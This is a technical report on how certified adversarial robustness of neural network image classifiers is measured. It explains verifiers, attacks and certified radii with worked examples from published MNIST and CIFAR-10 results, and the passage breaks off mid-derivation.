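# Certified adversarial robustness of neural networks: how it is measured and why reported accuracies change when results are rerun

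## What clean, adversarial and certified accuracy mean

Certified adversarial robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given input, usually an image, up to a stated size will make a neural network misclassify it. The subject grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, that a network then misclassifies, frequently with high confidence. Researchers tested many proposed defences by attacking them, and later attacks defeated several that had looked good on publication. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) cites this record as a reason for wanting proofs.

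A proof of this kind covers one image. To assess a whole network, researchers run a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, on a set of test images. The network's certified accuracy is the percentage of those images for which the verifier finds a proof. Papers usually print it beside the accuracy on unmodified images and the accuracy under attack. The three are easy to mix up, partly because their names vary between papers.

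### Images, pixels and the perturbation radius

Much of this work uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28×28 greyscale pixels, 784 in all. Researchers usually scale the pixel values so that 0 is black and 1 is white.

The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the guarantee covers. On MNIST, the usual choices are ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel. At ε = 0.3, all 784 pixels can change at once by up to 0.3 each, but changing a single pixel by 0.31 exceeds the radius. The Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) of a change within this radius can reach 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

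Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which would fool any classifier. A radius of 0.3 is more than half that size. The size of a radius also depends on how pixel values are scaled. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues moved one competing method's results to an appendix because that method normalised images differently, so the radii did not match.

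### Robustness at a single image

A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that has the highest score. Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$ on image $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The network is locally robust at $x$ within radius $\epsilon$ if

$$f_y(x') > f_i(x') \quad \text{for every } i \neq y \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

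The original image is itself one of the allowed $x'$. A network that misclassifies $x$ is therefore not robust there, however stable its answer.

The same condition can be written as a single number, the minimum margin:

$$m(x) \;=\; \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\; \min_{i \neq y}\; \bigl( f_y(x') - f_i(x') \bigr) \;>\; 0.$$

The difference in the brackets is the lead of the correct class over a rival. The two minimums pick out the closest rival and the worst point in the allowed region. If the lead is positive even there, it is positive everywhere in the region. (Tjeng and colleagues also require every pixel of $x'$ to stay between 0 and 1. A verifier that skips this restriction proves slightly more than it needs to, and may fail on an image that it could otherwise have certified.)

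The margin form is useful because $m(x)$ is hard to compute exactly but fairly easy to bound. An attack gives an upper bound by evaluating the network at a particular $x'$, since $m(x)$ can be no larger than the correct class's lead at that point. A verifier calculates a lower bound. Suppose the best attack leaves the correct class a lead of 0.4, and the verifier's lower bound is −0.2. The true margin then lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so we don't yet know whether the image is robust. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe attacks as over-estimating robustness and verification as under-estimating it. They also warn that when verification fails, the image may not be robust or the verifier's bound may be too loose.

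### Four accuracies and their order

Each of these is a share of the whole test set, including the images that the network gets wrong from the start.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Papers also call it natural or standard accuracy.
- Adversarial accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched within the radius.
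- True robust accuracy is the share with $m(x) > 0$, the images for which no perturbation within the radius causes an error, whether or not anyone can prove it.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved $m(x) > 0$. Some papers report verified error instead, which is 100% minus this.

They always fall in the same order:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{adversarial} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

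The first inequality requires the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never certifies an image for which an adversarial example exists, so every certified image is truly robust. The second holds because no attack can succeed on a truly robust image. The third holds because an image that the network misclassifies unperturbed already counts as a failure.

This order applies to accuracies measured on the same network, images and radius. One network's certified accuracy can exceed another's adversarial accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) certified 93.98% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.3 for a network trained partly to imitate another network, which scored only 93.83% under attack.

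For a fixed set of images and a fixed radius, clean accuracy and true robust accuracy depend only on the network. Adversarial accuracy also depends on the attack, and certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and how long it runs, so both can change even if the weights don't. A stronger attack lowers adversarial accuracy and a stronger verifier raises certified accuracy, while true robust accuracy stays fixed between them.

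Certified accuracy can be far lower than adversarial accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks, includes one network trained only on attacked images. At ε = 0.3, its adversarial accuracy is 93.83% and its certified accuracy is reported as roughly zero. The certified figure is based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds each. This is evidence that the network is hard to verify, but hardly any evidence that it is fragile. Certified accuracy also requires answers to be correct as well as stable, so a network that answers "three" to every image has a certified accuracy of only about 10%, even though its answer never changes.

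Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for what this report calls true robust accuracy. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest, so its true robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. They describe this as the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier. Mao and colleagues also define adversarial accuracy as the true share, but the figures they report come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on that share.

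### Projected gradient descent, and what its failure shows

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the allowed region around the image and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\bigr).$$

$L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For each pixel, the sign of the loss gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and the attack moves the pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction. If the pixel is then more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest value within $\epsilon$. An evaluator typically runs the attack from several random starts and counts it as successful if any run makes the network misclassify the image.

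The result depends on how hard one tries. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single MNIST network at ε = 0.3 in several ways:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% |
| One gradient step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Adversarial accuracy differs by 3.9 percentage points, or about 390 test images, between the weakest and the strongest of the four PGD settings. An evaluator who had stopped at 40 steps and one start would have counted all of those images as correctly classified under attack.

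Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that other methods that use only gradients would not do much better. But they acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss, and such points do exist.

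Gowal and colleagues show a case where an attack misses an adversarial example. They took a small network that looked robust and an image of an eight, and ran PGD at ε = 0.1 with 200 steps and 10 random starts. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exact solver, which covers the whole allowed region by working through cases, then found a different perturbation within the same radius that makes the network classify the image as a two. PGD had tried about 2,000 points, but the allowed region is a box in 784 dimensions with $2^{784}$ corners, roughly 1 followed by 236 zeros, so an attack can easily miss a misclassified image.

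For their own network at ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues report an error of 6.12% under the same PGD settings and a verified error of 8.05%, a difference of 193 images. For each of these images, the solver either found an adversarial example that PGD had missed or ran out of time, which Gowal and colleagues also count as a failure.

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image. Anyone can run the network on the altered image, confirm that the answer is wrong, and check that no pixel has changed by more than the allowed amount.

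### One published result, image by image

On a test set of 10,000 images, each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points, so an accuracy given to two decimals corresponds to an exact number of images. Mao and colleagues report 98.54% clean, 94.30% adversarial and 93.80% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 for a network they trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and trains against the resulting worst case. Their attack combined PGD with a search taken from the verifier, which had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

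The network classifies 9,854 images correctly, 9,430 survive the attack, and 9,380 have a proof. Subtraction gives the four groups:

| Status of the image | Number | Robust at ε = 0.3? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassified without any change | 146 | No |
| Correct at first, but the attack succeeds | 424 | No |
| Survives the attack, no proof | 50 | Unknown |
| Proved robust | 9,380 | Yes |

The first three groups add up to 620 images, the same number that Mao and colleagues report as uncertified for this network in a separate comparison.

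The 50 images in the third row are the only ones whose robustness is unknown. Each may have an adversarial example that the attack missed, or may be robust without the verifier having proved it in the time allowed. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 93.80% and 94.30%. A better verifier or more running time could move some of the 50 into the last row, and a better attack could move some into the second. Neither could move an image out of the last row, as long as the verifier is sound.

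The figure of 93.80% is the share of all 10,000 images on which every attack within the radius is proved to fail. It is not the chance that an attack on a given image fails, because every attack fails on those 9,380 images, while a successful one is already known for 424 others. Among the 9,854 images that the network classifies correctly before any attack, the proved share is 95.19%.

The unknown group may not shrink as results improve. The network of Melis and colleagues has 9,398 certified images, 18 more than this one, and 9,464 that survive attack. That leaves 66 unknown, compared with 50 for this network, but the two counts are only loosely comparable because the teams used different attacks and verifiers.

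### What the figure covers

The 93.80% figure applies only to one set of weights, the 10,000 MNIST test images, the ℓ∞ norm, and a radius of 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Within those limits, it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A robustness proof for one handwritten seven does not extend to new images, even other sevens. Certified accuracy on the test set therefore only estimates certified accuracy on new digits from the same source, with sampling error like that of any test score.

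The certificate doesn't cover most other kinds of change either. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along its edges, a change of up to 1.0 where the certificate allows 0.3. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST images with 15 kinds of corruption and found that certified training often helped, but that certified networks did worse than ordinary ones when the brightness changed. The certificate does cover some changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. The Euclidean length of a change is never smaller than its largest effect on one pixel, so a certificate at 0.3 in ℓ∞ also covers every change of ℓ2 length up to 0.3. That is a small radius, since the ℓ∞ changes it covers can have an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4. Larger ℓ2 radii need their own proofs, and results just beyond the trained radius can be much worse. Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of their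 MNIST network under attack dropped sharply just past 0.3.

The claim also does not cover a retrained network. The verifier checks a specific set of weights, and repeating the same training recipe produces different weights, so all 10,000 images must be verified again. A certified accuracy therefore does not by itself show that one training method is better than another. That comparison also depends on how much the result varies between training runs and whether both methods were tuned equally carefully. Even if the comparison is unfair, the 9,380 proofs remain valid for the network they describe.

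## How a verifier decides whether one image is robust

A verifier certifies an image by showing that the image's minimum margin is positive. It takes the trained network, the image with its correct label and the radius, and computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival class. An MNIST image has nine rival classes, so all nine bounds must be positive. Verifiers compute these bounds in different ways, and the choice of method alone can change the same network's certified accuracy from nearly zero to more than 60%.

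Most networks in this field alternate weighted sums with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. A single weighted sum is easy to bound exactly over a box of allowed inputs. So is a stable ReLU, one whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box, because it either always outputs 0 or always passes its input on. The difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, which output 0 for some allowed inputs and a positive value for others. Verifiers differ mainly in how they handle these.

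### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 0.5. At a radius of 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, each can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two hidden neurons, and the correct class has one rival:

$$s = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.9), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1.0),$$

$$\text{lead} = 0.09 + h_1 - h_2.$$

At the original input, s is 1.0, so the lead is 0.09 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.19.

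The margin depends only on s, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Up to s = 0.9, both neurons are off and the margin is 0.09. Between 0.9 and 1.0, only $h_1$ is on, and the margin rises to 0.19. Above 1.0, both neurons grow at the same rate, so the margin stays at 0.19. The minimum margin is therefore 0.09, which is positive, so the network is robust at this input. Nobody can do this by inspection for 784 pixels and thousands of neurons, so a verifier has to find the minimum indirectly.

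### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs only the weights and the range of each input, and works out the neurons' limits layer by layer. For a weighted sum with weights $w_i$ and constant $b$, the lower limit combines the low end of each input that has a positive weight with the high end of each input that has a negative weight:

$$\underline{z} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i\, \underline{x}_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\, \overline{x}_i.$$

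The upper limit swaps the two ends. At a ReLU, the method replaces any negative limit with 0.

In the example, the input to $h_1$ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so $h_1$ runs from 0 to 0.3. The input to $h_2$ runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so $h_2$ runs from 0 to 0.2. The lowest lead these limits allow is 0.09 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.11. This is negative, so intervals fail to certify the input even though it is robust.

The bound is too low because it combines $h_1 = 0$, which requires s to be at most 0.9, with $h_2 = 0.2$, which requires s to be 1.2. Interval bounds track each neuron's range separately, so they ignore that both neurons depend on the same s. Tjeng and colleagues point out that interval bounds are exact for the first weighted sums because the inputs vary independently. Error arises in later steps, and Mao and colleagues note that it grows exponentially with the number of layers.

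The method is still sound. At each step, the computed range contains every value the neuron can take, so the true minimum margin can't lie below the final bound. A range that is too wide can make a proof fail, but it can't produce a false proof if the computer's arithmetic is exact. In practice, rounding errors have to be handled separately. The other methods are sound for the same reason, since each covers every way the network can behave within the radius, and possibly some ways it can't.

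Computing the intervals takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, one for each limit. For a network with $l$ layers of $w$ neurons, Li and colleagues put the amount of computation on the order of $l w^2$, which is also the order of the number of weights.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, keeps track of the shared inputs by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose that the neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. Then

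$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any slope } 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope can be chosen. CROWN usually sets the slope to 1 if the range of $z$ reaches further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. Stable ReLUs need no lines, since they are already linear.

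The algorithm then works backwards from the lead. A larger $h_1$ helps the correct class, so the worst case uses the lower line for $h_1$. A larger $h_2$ hurts it, so the worst case uses the upper line for $h_2$. The input to $h_1$ ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, which gives slope 1 and $h_1 \ge s - 0.9$. The input to $h_2$ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, which gives $h_2 \le 0.5s - 0.4$. Together:

$$\text{lead} \;\ge\; 0.09 + (s - 0.9) - (0.5s - 0.4) \;=\; 0.5s - 0.41.$$

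The right-hand side is smallest at s = 0.8, where it equals −0.01. This bound is 0.10 higher than the interval bound because s now appears in both terms and partly cancels, but it is still negative, so the input remains uncertified.

In a deeper network, the substitution continues layer by layer until only the pixels are left. The linear function is then easy to minimise over a box, by setting each pixel to one end of its range according to the sign of its coefficient. Most of the computation goes into finding the limits $l$ and $u$ for neurons in the inner layers, since each neuron needs its own backward calculation. Li and colleagues give the running time as the order of $l w^3$, where $l$ is now the number of layers and $w$ their width, which is $w$ times that for intervals. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, takes the inner limits from intervals and uses lines only for the final output.

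### Linear relaxation with optimised slopes

CROWN's slope rule is only a rule of thumb. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can search for the slope that gives the highest one. With slope α for $h_1$, the bound in the example is

$$\min\,(\,0.09 - 0.1\alpha,\;\; -0.11 + 0.3\alpha\,),$$

where the first expression is the value at s = 0.8 and the second is the value at s = 1.2. A slope of 0 gives −0.11, no better than intervals, and a slope of 1 gives −0.01. The best choice is 0.5. At that slope s cancels completely, and the bound is 0.04 across the whole box. The input is now certified, although the network, the image and the radius are the same as before.

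A real network has a slope for every unstable ReLU, and the program adjusts them all together by gradient ascent. Each step takes about as much computation as one run of linear relaxation. The slopes at every step give a sound bound, so the program can stop as soon as the bound is positive, even if it hasn't found the best slopes.

This method is still incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true robustness property however long it runs. No slope brings the bound above 0.04, but the true minimum is 0.09. The 0.05 gap comes from the upper line for $h_2$, whose slope is fixed.

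### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming removes the approximation by describing each unstable ReLU exactly. Tjeng and colleagues give each one an on-off variable $a$, and write $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ as

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l\,(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a$ is 0, the first and third conditions force $h$ to be 0. If $a$ is 1, the second and fourth force $h$ to equal $z$. A general-purpose solver takes these conditions for every unstable neuron, along with the allowed range of each pixel, and returns the exact minimum lead and an input that attains it. In the example, the minimum is 0.09, and any allowed input with s no greater than 0.9 attains it.

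Solvers first let $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem a linear program that computers can solve quickly. In the example, its minimum is 0.04, the same as with the best slope, because both methods enclose the ReLU in the same triangle. The minimum occurs at s = 0.9, where the solver sets $a$ to 0.25 for $h_2$, so the neuron outputs 0.05 instead of its real output of 0. To rule out fractional values of $a$, the solver tries $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ separately, and the smaller of the two results is 0.09. To check only whether the lead can become negative, the solver can skip this step because 0.04 is already positive.

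On real networks, too, the solver often doesn't have to branch. Tjeng and colleagues tested an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, and for at least half of the images the solver never branched. Verification took 3.52 seconds per image on average, with 3.44 seconds spent computing $l$ and $u$ for the neurons and 0.08 seconds on the final problem. To find these limits, their program first uses interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for neurons that the intervals leave unstable. The speed depended on tight limits. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced each pair $l$, $u$ with $-M$, $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $|l|$ and $|u|$, as several earlier verifiers did, the average time rose to about 77 minutes.

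### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers branch on the variables $a$. Specialised branch-and-bound verifiers branch on the ReLUs directly, and bound each case with fast linear relaxation instead of a linear program. The verifier first bounds the lead over the whole box. If the bound is negative, it picks an unstable ReLU and bounds its "on" and "off" cases separately. It closes every case whose bound is positive and splits the others again.

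In the example, one split on the sign of $h_2$'s input is enough:

- If s is at most 1.0, $h_2$ is 0. Since $h_1$ is never negative, the lead is at least 0.09.
- If s is at least 1.0, $h_2$ equals s − 1.0. The other neuron must now be on as well, because its threshold is only 0.9, so the lead is 0.09 + (s − 0.9) − (s − 1.0) = 0.19.

The smaller value, 0.09, is the exact minimum. Fixing $h_2$ also fixed $h_1$ in one of the two cases. In the other, leaving $h_1$ unfixed did not change the minimum, so the verifier never had to split on $h_1$.

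This method is complete, meaning that it can decide whether any image is robust, given enough time. There are finitely many cases in which every unstable ReLU is fixed, and the network is linear in each one, so a linear program finds the exact minimum. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe this as the standard way to build a complete verifier from incomplete bounds in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They use αβ-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with splitting.

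Each split can double the number of cases. Li and colleagues give a worst-case running time of the order of $2^{lw}$ for both mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth entirely, because exact verification is NP-complete, and no known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size, which here is the size of the network. Li and colleagues also cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would.

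### Proved, refuted or undecided

A complete verifier with a time limit can prove that the lead stays positive, find an allowed input with a negative lead, or run out of time. Changing the constant 0.09 in the example produces all three outcomes. Each row of this table is a different network that classifies the original input correctly.

| Constant in the lead | Intervals | Slope 1 | Best slope | True minimum |
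| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

With a constant of 0.03, the network is robust, but proving this requires splitting. With −0.02, the input (0.4, 0.4) is an adversarial example, because it turns both neurons off and the correct class then scores 0.02 below another class. A verifier that runs out of time before the first split has only the best-slope bound, which is negative for both networks, so the result for both is "undecided". Similarly, when an incomplete verifier fails to prove robustness, its result doesn't show whether the network is robust.

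Undecided images count as not certified because certified accuracy has to be a lower bound on true robust accuracy. If some of them have adversarial examples, counting them all as certified would put the figure above the true value. Leaving them out of the total could also inflate it, since a verifier that settled only the ten easiest images and proved all ten robust would score 100%.

A verifier can leave so many images undecided that its results don't show which of two networks is more robust. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with identical architecture at ε = 0.1. One was trained on images altered by PGD, and the other with a certified training method that minimises a bound obtained from a linear program. For the PGD-trained network, the verifier found adversarial examples for 4.21% of the images and left another 3.00% (300 images) undecided after 1,200 seconds each, so the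 true robust accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%. The verifier decided every image for the other network, whose true robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. That network has a clearly higher certified accuracy, but the PGD-trained network could still be more robust, because its true robust accuracy may be as high as 95.79%.

### Exact accuracy on MNIST

The 95.62% figure comes from a run over the full test set, which took about 10 hours on eight processors. Tjeng and colleagues repeated this for larger radii, each time with a new network of the same architecture given certified training at that radius. The verifier again determined whether each of the 10,000 images was robust. The table converts their error rates to accuracies and adds the best earlier certified result for each network, which came from an incomplete verifier based on linear relaxation.

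| Radius ε | Adversarial accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Certified by the earlier verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

The true value is known for these results, so the errors of both PGD and the earlier verifier can be measured. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed adversarial examples for 27 images, and the earlier verifier failed to certify 144 images that are robust. At ε = 0.4, the two numbers were 976 and 1,351. This comparison favored the earlier verifier, because the networks were trained against the same kind of bound that it computes. An incomplete verifier usually does much worse on networks that weren't trained this way.

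### Why unstable ReLUs make exact verification expensive

If k ReLUs are unstable, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of on and off. Not all of them can occur. In the two-neuron example, $h_2$ cannot be on while $h_1$ is off, so only three of the four combinations are possible, and a good bound often closes a case long before it fixes every neuron. But the number of unstable ReLUs predicts the running time much better than the size of the network does, as the averages that Tjeng and colleagues report for MNIST at ε = 0.1 show:

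| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as the PGD-trained one but takes a third of the time to verify, and the network with only 500 ReLUs takes the longest. Verification time also depends on how many rival classes simple bounds can rule out before the solver starts. These bounds ruled out between six and seven of the nine rivals for the fastest network and none for the slowest.

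A complete verifier isn't always the stronger one in practice. On the slowest network, the complete mixed-integer verifier left 1,645 images undecided within the time limit. An earlier, incomplete verifier had certified 372 of them. It used semidefinite relaxation, which tightens linear relaxation by adding constraints on products of neuron values. The network's certified training method had used the same relaxation.

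Training can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, since that number depends on the weights. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) started with an MNIST network trained only on attacked images. With a limit of one hour per image, the mixed-integer verifier certified 19 of the first 100 images at ε = 0.1. It took almost 50 minutes per image on average, so the full test set would take most of a year. They then trained new networks with a penalty on large weights and set the smallest weights to zero, which leaves the solver fewer variables. With a limit of two minutes per image, the verifier certified 89.13% of the full test set. Removing some ReLUs as well raised this to 91.58%.

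To make more ReLUs stable, Xiao and colleagues added a second penalty for each neuron:

$$-\tanh(1 + u \cdot l).$$

The penalty is close to −1, its lowest value, when $l$ and $u$ have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, the ReLU is unstable, and the penalty rises towards +1 as their product becomes more negative. During training, $l$ and $u$ are computed with interval arithmetic, which is quick and never labels an unstable ReLU as stable. With this penalty, the average time to verify an image fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, and the certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 rose to 94.33%.

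The 19% and 94.33% figures come from different networks, sets of images and time limits, so the rise doesn't show that robustness improved by 75 points. The original network may have been about as robust as the final one, with a verifier too slow to prove it. Xiao and colleagues clearly produced a network whose robustness can be proved, which is what matters to someone who needs the proof.

### One network, several certified accuracies

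Certified accuracy can depend on the verifier even when the network's weights stay fixed. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) applied several incomplete verifiers to one MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons. At ε = 0.15, the loosest version of a semidefinite relaxation certified 0% of the images, a verifier based on linear programming certified 14%, and the full semidefinite relaxation certified 84%. PGD found adversarial examples for the other 16%, so no verifier could correctly certify more than 84%. The loosest version omitted three of the usual constraints. Restoring one of them, the condition that a ReLU never outputs a negative number, raised its result from 0% to 84%.

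These percentages probably describe very few images. Maleki and Adibi don't give the number, but every accuracy in their main comparison is an even number, which would fit a sample of 50, where 84% means 42 images. A small sample would also make sense because the full relaxation took more than five hours per image. All 10,000 would have taken about six years on the same machine. Their results for a second network call for more caution. The semidefinite accuracies are identical to those for the first network, as are the running times to a hundredth of a minute, and Maleki and Adibi don't explain how two different networks could produce the same results.

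Maleki and Adibi propose running the verifiers in sequence, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and stopping at the first proof. Every verifier in the sequence is sound, so one proof is enough, whatever the others return. The sequence can also certify more images than the tightest verifier does alone. At ε = 0.25, linear programming certified 14% of the images for the first network, the semidefinite relaxation certified 22%, and the two in sequence certified 36%. The total is exactly the sum of the two, so no image was certified by both. In theory the semidefinite relaxation, which is tighter, should have certified most of the 14% as well, but Maleki and Adibi report that its solver often failed to converge.

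Mao and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The radius was 2/255, or two of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. Each row below is one network, named after its training method. All six methods train with intervals, and the last four combine them with attacks.

| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified with branch and bound | Adversarial accuracy |
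| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

For the MTL-IBP network, intervals certify 62 images, CROWN-IBP 2,331, and the complete verifier 6,441. Each count gives a correct lower limit on the network's true robust accuracy, which lies between 64.41% and 67.69%. A rerun with CROWN-IBP that gives 23.31% is therefore consistent with the published 64.41%. Refuting the published figure would require an adversarial example for one of the 6,441 certified images.

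The choice of verifier also affects which training method appears best. Intervals rank the six networks in exactly the reverse order of branch and bound, because training affects how tight a network's interval bounds are. IBP training keeps the network's interval bounds tight, so a better verifier adds less than two percentage points to its certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP network was trained on a weighted sum of an attack loss and an interval loss, with a weight of only 1% on the interval loss, so its interval bounds are loose. Mao and colleagues found that intervals leave 3.42% of its neurons possibly unstable, although only 1.53% switched on and off across sampled inputs within the radius. For the IBP network, the shares were much closer, at 1.26% and 0.97%.

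Researchers now usually combine fast verification methods with complete ones. Mao and colleagues tried interval bounds first, then CROWN-IBP, and used branch and bound only on images that neither had certified, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. This still took about 75 hours for the MTL-IBP network. Much of that time may be unnecessary if the aim is only to compare training methods. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at the same radius fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the same networks still offered the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy.

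## How the certified radius is computed and reported

Some methods calculate a certified radius for each image, which is the largest radius within which they can prove that the network's correct answer stays the same. These radii carry more information than certified accuracy, which at ε = 0.3 counts images that are provably safe up to 0.31 and 0.45 equally and leaves out an image that is provably safe only up to 0.29. They also depend on more choices. The norm, the pixel scale and, for one popular method, the number of random samples can all change the reported radius even when the network's weights stay fixed.

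### From single radii to a curve

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) defines an image's robust radius as the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. If the network misclassifies the image, the robust radius is 0. The certified radius is a lower bound on the robust radius. An image counts towards certified accuracy at ε if its certified radius is at least ε.

A verifier that works at a fixed ε can also find a radius by bisection. A proof at 0.2 covers every smaller radius, so the evaluator might start at 0.2, try 0.3 if the proof succeeds or 0.1 if it fails, and keep halving the gap. Each step requires another verification run, so the search takes a long time with a slow verifier. Other methods produce a radius directly.

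The certified accuracy at a given radius is the percentage of all test images whose certified radius is at least that large. Suppose a network misclassifies two of ten test images, and the certified radii of the other eight are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6. Its certified accuracy is then 80% at radius 0.2, 60% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0. A plot of certified accuracy against radius starts at the clean accuracy and drops in steps, losing ten percentage points as the radius passes each image's certified radius. With thousands of test images, the steps are so small that the plot looks like a smooth curve.

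The average certified radius is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as 0. Here it is 6.0 / 10 = 0.60. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, because each image contributes a strip one tenth high and as long as its radius. If the easiest image's radius rose from 1.6 to 3.6, the average would rise by a third, to 0.80, but certified accuracy at every radius up to 1.6 would stay the same.

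### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz bound

One fast way to calculate a radius is to limit how quickly the network's scores can change. A Lipschitz bound is a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the vector of scores by more than $L d$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that no change $\delta$ can alter a correct answer if

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;<\; \frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

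The numerator is the correct class's lead on the unmodified image, which is its score minus the highest other score. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the lead is a difference between two scores. If the vector of scores moves a distance $t$, the correct class's score can fall by $t/\sqrt{2}$ while the other score rises by the same amount, which shrinks the lead by $\sqrt{2}\,t$.

A separate bound for each pair of classes usually gives a larger radius. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, calculate it for a ReLU network with $n$ layers as

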